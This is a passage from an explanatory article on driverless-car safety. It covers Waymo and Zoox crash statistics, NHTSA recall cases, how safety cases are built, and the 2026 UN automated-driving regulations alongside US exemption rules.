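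Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the benchmark's. The category includes both hitting and being hit, and Waymo does not publish who was at fault. The totals therefore can't show whether human drivers are running into cautious robotaxis or the robotaxis sometimes brake without good reason.

Insurance claims give some indication of fault. In a study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

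### An independent comparison and the missing miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own.

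Crash records of driverless fleets include many minor incidents, so analysts must first decide which crashes to count. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until the order changed in 2025, companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside at the entrance to a car park. Even in Waymo's current data, 41 per cent of collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

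The IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each remaining crash. They counted any crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent qualified. Waymo cars operating without a driver had 64 of these, 68 per cent fewer than the about 200 that human drivers would have had. If the researchers had wrongly excluded another 32 Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 52 per cent.

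Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own page shows 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they are based on different years, benchmarks and kinds of crash.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not the miles driven or whether a human driver was on board for those miles. Cruise, which also ran robotaxis in this period, had 50 qualifying crashes, compared with 89 for Waymo when supervised driving is included. Cruise had the lower rate only if it drove more than 56 per cent as far as Waymo, which nobody outside the company can check. According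 to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, there is also no clear standard for which incidents companies must report.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) concludes that the driverless cars are safer than human drivers when deployed on a limited scale, but that the reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Stopped school buses

Recall reports can explain individual failures that a crash rate doesn't show. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

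In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a conflict between two rules. Its software is also designed to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This had caused no such problem until the 20 August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the stopped car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved to get out of the way.

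Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Avoiding an obstruction no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a school bus, which in a rulebook would mean ranking the duty to stay stopped higher. The cause was therefore an incorrect ranking of rules, and a change in prediction exposed it. Testing the prediction software alone could have shown better accuracy without revealing the problem.

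The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had recorded happened after November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had further improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

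The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. Waymo linked 12 police citations and no collisions to the original fault. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's schools recorded six more. In its information request to Waymo, NHTSA also counted passing a bus that was only beginning to extend its stop arm. These counts don't give a violation rate, which would also require the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report gives neither that rate nor Waymo's.

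### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas.

Since the car had detected the water, the main fault was in its response. The recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), does not specify whether a written rule or a learned policy made the car keep driving. Waymo's first remedy did not change this response. It used weather restrictions and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

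The restrictions narrow the operational design domain, so the cars encounter fewer floods, but a car could still respond the same way to a flood that the restrictions don't cover.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

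Waymo suspended freeway driving and updated the software of 3,871 vehicles. The update was meant to recognize construction zones better and give them higher priority. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one, which limits the harm if recognition is late or uncertain. Waymo added better information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

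Eight more Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall documents in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways elsewhere in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo announced another recall while it was still working on the remedy.

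None of the 11 later entries caused a collision, and Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison with human drivers. These incidents therefore could not have affected its published crash rates, even though driving at speed among road workers is dangerous.

### Hand signals and emergency scenes

Waymo issued a second recall at the same time, over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. Each recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In May 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and when the junction ahead cleared, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain the command while the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed a software update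 on 6 November to improve the response to such signals.

If the state in a Markov decision process contains only what the cameras can see now, it no longer includes an officer's command once the officer is hidden from view. A constraint such as "do not move while an officer has told you to stop" then can't be applied. The state has to include the last command and whether anyone has cancelled it. Waymo did not disclose how its software represents such commands, so this explains the type of failure rather than the exact fault in its code.

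On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about a wider problem of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo as the main target. In June, an officer had to move a Waymo car that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

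A car that stops in front of a fire engine may not touch anyone, so a safety constraint that counts only collisions does not penalize it. Stopping is also the usual fail-safe manoeuvre. To prevent this harm, a designer has to define a separate unsafe event, such as delaying an emergency vehicle, and give the car a safe way to clear the road. In its letter, NHTSA describes many incidents and does not attribute them to a single cause.

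On 20 June 2026, an empty vehicle operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene. Firefighters had not yet placed cones. The vehicle braked hard, steered away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox said that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. This points mainly to a perception problem, although the car also needs a rule for what to do once it detects smoke.

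Zoox found no other event of this kind, and nobody was hurt. It took extra steps to keep its vehicles away from fires while it prepared a software update to improve how they detect and respond to smoke. By 16 July, it had updated all 105 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026).

Earlier Zoox recalls had other causes, including prediction and detection errors. In April 2025, a Zoox vehicle collided with a car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* attributes the problem to overconfident predictions of another vehicle's behaviour at more than 40 miles per hour. A month later, Zoox recalled software that might not detect a person lying right beside a vehicle moving at less than half a metre per second (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*). A safety filter that relies on the same predictions or detections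 would make the same errors, even if its formulas were correct.

### Using road records to test the next release

Testers can build a new scenario from each of these failures, but they need to vary it as well as replay the original incident. For the hidden officer, they can vary how long traffic blocks the view, whether a gap opens, and whether the officer moves while out of view. For school buses, they can also vary the predictions, since the original fault appeared only after those changed.

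Developers can also use the records to correct assumptions in the simulator. If the simulated roadworks always have advance signs and a complete row of cones, a policy can pass every test and still enter a lane through a gap between cones. If simulated fires always have cones around them, the tests never show whether the car recognizes smoke. The fleet's recordings also let developers measure how often such situations arise, and importance sampling requires these frequencies to weight each simulated crash.

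Recalls are a biased sample of failures. Police, schools and remote staff notice some mistakes more easily than others, and a company may fix a fault before it causes a reportable incident. A policy may therefore handle some situations badly even if those failures have never led to a recall.

Road records can also show whether earlier predictions were right. In Waymo's simulations of fatal human crashes around Chandler, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The later 95 per cent fall in serious-injury crashes is consistent with these results, but it doesn't confirm the 82 per cent figure because the road data include non-fatal crashes and any new kinds of crash that the software causes.

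A direct check would compare the crash rate a developer predicted for a release with the actual rate after that release. Waymo describes its road data as a check on its pre-release safety process, but its data page compares the observed crash rates with those of human drivers, not with Waymo's own forecasts. The shifted power law study compared simulated crash rates with real ones, but it tested a model of traffic rather than a developer's forecast for its own fleet.

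Such a check would be easy for the whole fleet but hard for a single release. Suppose a developer had predicted 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, the fleet would average about 136 crashes over 271.3 million miles, so Waymo's actual count of about 183 would be clear evidence that the prediction was wrong. A new release would average five crashes over its first 10 million miles at the same rate, but it would have seven or more about 24 per cent of the time, so seven crashes would be only weak evidence against the prediction.

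## Safety cases and approval rules

A *safety case* sets out the reasoning behind a judgement about whether there is enough evidence to release a driverless car. It states a claim about the car's safety in a particular use, divides the claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. This evidence may include a proof about the car's safety filter, crash rates from simulation, results from a test track and some road records.

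### A claim about following distance

Suppose a developer claims that "the policy keeps a safe distance in the ODD", where the operational design domain (ODD) is dry motorways at up to 72 km/h. This claim is too vague to check because it doesn't define "safe distance". The developer can define it with the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula. At 72 km/h, the formula gives about 43 metres if the car responds within half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, and the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

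The claim must also apply to the policy and its safety filter together, because the proof does not cover the network. It must exclude the first three seconds after another vehicle cuts in, which need a separate claim.

The argument is that the filter blocks any action the network outputs that would make the gap too short. The argument holds only if five other claims are true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
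|---|---|---|
| The distance is long enough to stop in | A computer-checked proof | One of the assumptions below is false |
| The filter blocks every action that breaks the rule | Code review, and simulation with a network that keeps proposing bad actions | A software fault |
| The car responds and brakes as assumed | Timed runs and braking tests on a track | An overloaded computer or worn tyres |
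| Vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² | Recordings of traffic in the ODD | The vehicle ahead hits something and stops almost at once |
| The sensors detect the vehicle ahead and measure its position and speed accurately | Real drives, compared with more precise measurements | An unusual or partly hidden vehicle |

The claim about the sensors is probably the most likely to fail. If they miss a stopped lorry, the filter's input shows no obstacle and it allows any acceleration, so the proof and the braking tests no longer help. Evidence for this claim is also slow to collect. Suppose the car met 3,000 stopped or slow vehicles in test drives and detected all of them in time. At 95 per cent confidence, its miss rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If it meets such a vehicle every 100 kilometres, that is one miss per 100,000 kilometres. To support a rate of one per million kilometres,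 the developer needs 30,000 encounters without a miss, or about three million kilometres of driving.

More simulated runs do not help if the simulator gives the filter exact positions. The developer could add an independent set of sensors, or lower the top speed so that the car can still stop when it detects a lorry late.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted two regulations for automated driving systems. According to CTV News, the forum passed identical rules in two votes, one for each of two international agreements with partly different members. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, write such rules into their own law.

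Under both, a manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, meaning a company's procedures for finding hazards, approving changes and learning from incidents. Auditors examine these procedures throughout the driving system's life, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Unlike the safety case, which covers the vehicle, the audit covers the company, so a company with good procedures can pass it and still release a policy with a serious defect.

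The manufacturer also has to test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and submit a safety case showing that the vehicle can perform the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists these duties along with monitoring and reporting after release. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data. A proposed amendment from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require it to keep camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after.

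NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a GTR is established by the forum's vote. Each country in the agreement is then expected to start bringing all or part of the regulation into national law, or to explain in writing why it can't. GTR No. 26 has therefore existed since the vote, but no manufacturer has to follow it until a country adopts it.

UN Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. In its treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of January 2027. UN News reported a period of roughly one month, but the treaty notice takes precedence, and the secretary of the UN working party also told AFP that he expected the regulation to enter into force in January. A country that accepts the regulation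 can still choose not to apply it from the date it enters into force.

### Why there are few fixed pass marks

Older vehicle rules often set a test with a numerical limit, such as a maximum stopping distance. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the new drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the session report and shows that the regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. A test that suits a motorway lorry may make no sense for a slow shuttle bus.

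Fixed tests also provide limited evidence about rare crashes. A car that passes all 50 of an authority's tests could still fail in about 6 per cent of similar situations. Once the tests are public, a developer can train a policy on exactly those situations, and passing is then only weak evidence that the policy can handle others.

As a general standard, the rules require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver and to avoid creating unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they determine this level of safety, and no approach would be presumed better than the others.

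Two manufacturers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same policy. One might compare the car's braking with that of a reference driver in a set of sudden cut-ins. The other might compare its crash rate with that of attentive drivers on the same roads. A policy that responds well to cut-ins but causes too many of them could pass the first comparison and fail the second.

The result then depends on how closely the authority questions the manufacturer's choice. Since the countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognize one another's approvals, a lenient decision in one of them can allow the car onto roads in the others. The UN working group has listed a review of the mutual recognition provisions as future work.

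### What the rules ask of simulation

A manufacturer that submits a low simulated crash rate must also show that the test environment is credible, by comparing the simulator with real measurements for the situations in which it uses the simulator. The European Union's existing approval law for automated driving already sets a similar requirement through its criteria for assessing results from virtual test tools.

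The UN group has also drafted guidance, which explains the rules but adds no obligations. The drafts and proposals summarized in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) give a better idea of what assessors might look for. Assessors can run their own *confirmatory tests*, which may take place in simulation if the simulator can represent the test conditions. A simulator that matches the car's braking only on dry roads would not qualify for tests on snow. Tests may also reach or exceed the limits of the ODD, which would show whether the car recognizes that it should stop driving.

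A European Commission proposal judges whether tests cover enough by the operating environment, the skills the car needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. According to the proposal, none of these is enough by itself. For instance, a million simulated merges may cover every combination of speed and gap but include no police officer directing traffic.

The guidance is less definite about numbers. For tests with human participants, the Commission's proposals encourage manufacturers to explain their sample sizes with calculations. But for tests of the system's fallback response when it can't continue normally, a revised proposal dropped its references to statistical methods and asks manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios. An assessor would have to work out without guidance how little a few successful tests prove.

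Some of the proposals address ways of counting that make a policy look safer than it is. If the car is in a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the driving system played a part, the manufacturer must also show, before approval, how it dealt with the causes. This criterion is broader than fault, so it can include collisions that the car provoked. The regulation also forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, which makes approval harder for a policy that avoids collisions by stopping at the end of a slip road. A British proposal clarifies that the rule still permits ordinary interactions, such as joining from a slip road, even though other drivers may have to adjust their speed.

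Another British proposal would require the system to have a strategy for detecting and following instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic. The manufacturer may rely on remote staff for this, but the safety case then also needs evidence that the staff respond in time and that the radio link works.

### Retraining a learned policy

In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Professor Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on automated driving at the university, describes the regulation as technology-neutral. A manufacturer therefore has to meet the same safety level whether its policy comes from reinforcement learning, imitation or hand-written code. However, the draft GTR did contain a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, and two industry associations submitted a paper to clarify it in December 2025, according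 to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025).

Other UN documents are more specific about retraining. In 2024 the same forum adopted recommendations on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes in *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*. Under these recommendations, software updates from AI must not significantly change certified functions unless the manufacturer resumes certification. Another document on the site, which names reinforcement learning among the main approaches, rules out learning on the road in regulated safety systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, retraining creates a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again, then release as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156.

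It is hard to decide when a change is significant. In ordinary software, an engineer can often tell which functions a change affects, but with a retrained network the developer has to find out by testing. Even a limited update can affect other driving behavior, as Waymo's school bus recall showed. The UN group lists system updates and their thresholds as topics for further work.

How much a developer has to repeat also depends on how it built the safety case. In the following-distance example, the sensor evidence remains valid if perception is separate from the policy, although the new policy may drive closer to the limit and make errors more dangerous. If one end-to-end network handles both perception and driving, and the filter uses its detections, retraining undermines the evidence for the weakest claim, and the developer may need another 30,000 encounters.

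Repeating the full approval for every version could be slow. If a developer finishes a new version every two weeks and approval takes three months, the cars on the road are about six versions behind and lack any safety fixes made since. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system as an alternative to re-approving model updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). This would speed up fixes, but the authority would judge the policy itself even less and rely more on the company's procedures. As a compromise, the authority could keep a hidden set of test scenes and run every new version through them.

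### Three voluntary standards

Developers can also use industry standards to build a safety case. *UL 4600*, first published in the United States in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover but doesn't set pass marks. For a learned policy, the developer must argue, among other things, that the training data suit the ODD and that the network copes with unfamiliar inputs. The standard also calls for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show whether an assumption still holds after release. In the example, one indicator could be how often vehicles ahead brake harder than 8 m/s².

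*ISO 21448* (2022) covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a policy pulling out in front of a lorry because its training included no such lorry. The standard requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the risk from known ones, and keep searching for unknown ones. A low average cost in training doesn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't show which conditions produce the remaining cost.

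*ISO 34502*, also from 2022, provides a scenario-based method for testing automated vehicles on motorways. It groups difficulties into those that affect perception, those caused by other traffic, and those that affect control of the vehicle, such as a slippery surface. The tests cover dangers that a developer can reasonably foresee and that the car could prevent. They measure the car's behaviour, so the same scenarios apply to learned and hand-written policies. Testing a policy only with exact positions from a simulator would leave out the perception difficulties.

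### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and they do not need government approval before they sell it. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and require a recall. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but contain no test of how well a policy drives, so a car with ordinary controls can meet all of them whatever policy drives it. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits from two agencies before a company can launch a paid driverless service, according to InsideEVs.

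Zoox self-certified that its vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met federal safety standards. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether this was true. The agency closed the investigation in 2025 by granting an exemption. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met all the standards, Just Auto reported.

Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals, and InsideEVs says that Tesla would need similar approval to put it on the road. However, Tesla can certify the car without an exemption if it meets the standards as built. A compliance audit can show whether it does, but not whether the car yields to pedestrians or recognizes a closed lane, because the standards don't cover driving behaviour.

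### Zoox's exemption and the pending federal standards

Zoox's second exemption, in force from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, allows it to run a commercial service, which the 2025 exemption did not. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility, brakes and occupant protection. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reports a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

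The legal basis for the exemption, according to NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, is that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Establishing how safely the policy drives is much harder than seeing why a car without a driver may not need a mirror. NHTSA deals with this difficulty partly through *Operational Authorizations*, which it can update and expand as the technology matures. The law firm Baker Donelson describes this as continuing oversight rather than a single finding of compliance.

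Zoox must also submit additional reports, base all its remote operators in the United States, and publish a map of where its vehicles operate. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds a serious safety problem. Carscoops (2026) attributes these details to Reuters.

Road data alone could not have justified the decision. Even if Zoox put the full 2,500 vehicles on the road at the start of each year and each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would take until the exemption expires to cover about 274 million miles, just short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated. NHTSA had to base its decision on other evidence, and the conditions let it respond if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

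Federal rules for the driving itself are still pending. NHTSA plans to develop the first national performance standards for automated vehicles with a consortium linked to SAE, an engineering association. It also wants to make exemptions easier to obtain. In October 2026, NHTSA submitted an outline to the UN group with possible chapters on safety cases, roadworks and interactions with emergency responders. Driverless fleets had already failed in the last two areas on public roads.

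### Whether outsiders can check the evidence

Supporters argue that safety cases suit systems that keep changing. A fixed list of tests written in 2025 might not have included heavy smoke without cones, or an officer who disappears behind traffic. A developer can add a claim about each as soon as an incident shows it is needed, whereas changing a regulation takes years. The law firm Shoosmiths describes the UN regulation as performance-based and says this supports innovation. Khastgir adds that common rules will spare developers the confusion and extra work of separate national approaches.

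Critics object that the public can't check an argument whose evidence is secret. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, made this objection to Zoox's exemption. The public files include useful material, such as Zoox's answers to NHTSA's questions, its training for first responders and its emergency response guide. But NHTSA published the application with redactions where Zoox had asked for confidentiality, so outsiders have to trust that the regulator asked the right questions about the evidence they can't see.

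Developers have published some of their safety reasoning. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, released an outline of its safety case in 2021, and Waymo described its approach in 2023. Zoox published a safety framework in August 2026, shortly after its exemption took effect. Outsiders can use these documents to examine the structure of a company's argument and point out missing claims. To check whether the claims are true, they also need test results, including the number of failures and how much driving the tests covered.

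Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, since rivals could copy a network's design and publishing every test scene would make it easier to train a policy to pass them. But the sensor claim in the following-distance example is based only on 3,000 encounters with no misses. A developer could publish those two numbers, and the conditions in which it collected them, without revealing anything about the network. Readers could then calculate that the evidence is consistent with a miss rate as high as one in 1,000.

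In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules but regards them as the start of a developing framework, not as final validation of the technology. The UN group expects at least two more rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group could learn from reports on cars in service which assumptions in the first approved safety cases were wrong, if manufacturers record how often each assumption fails as well as how often the car crashes.
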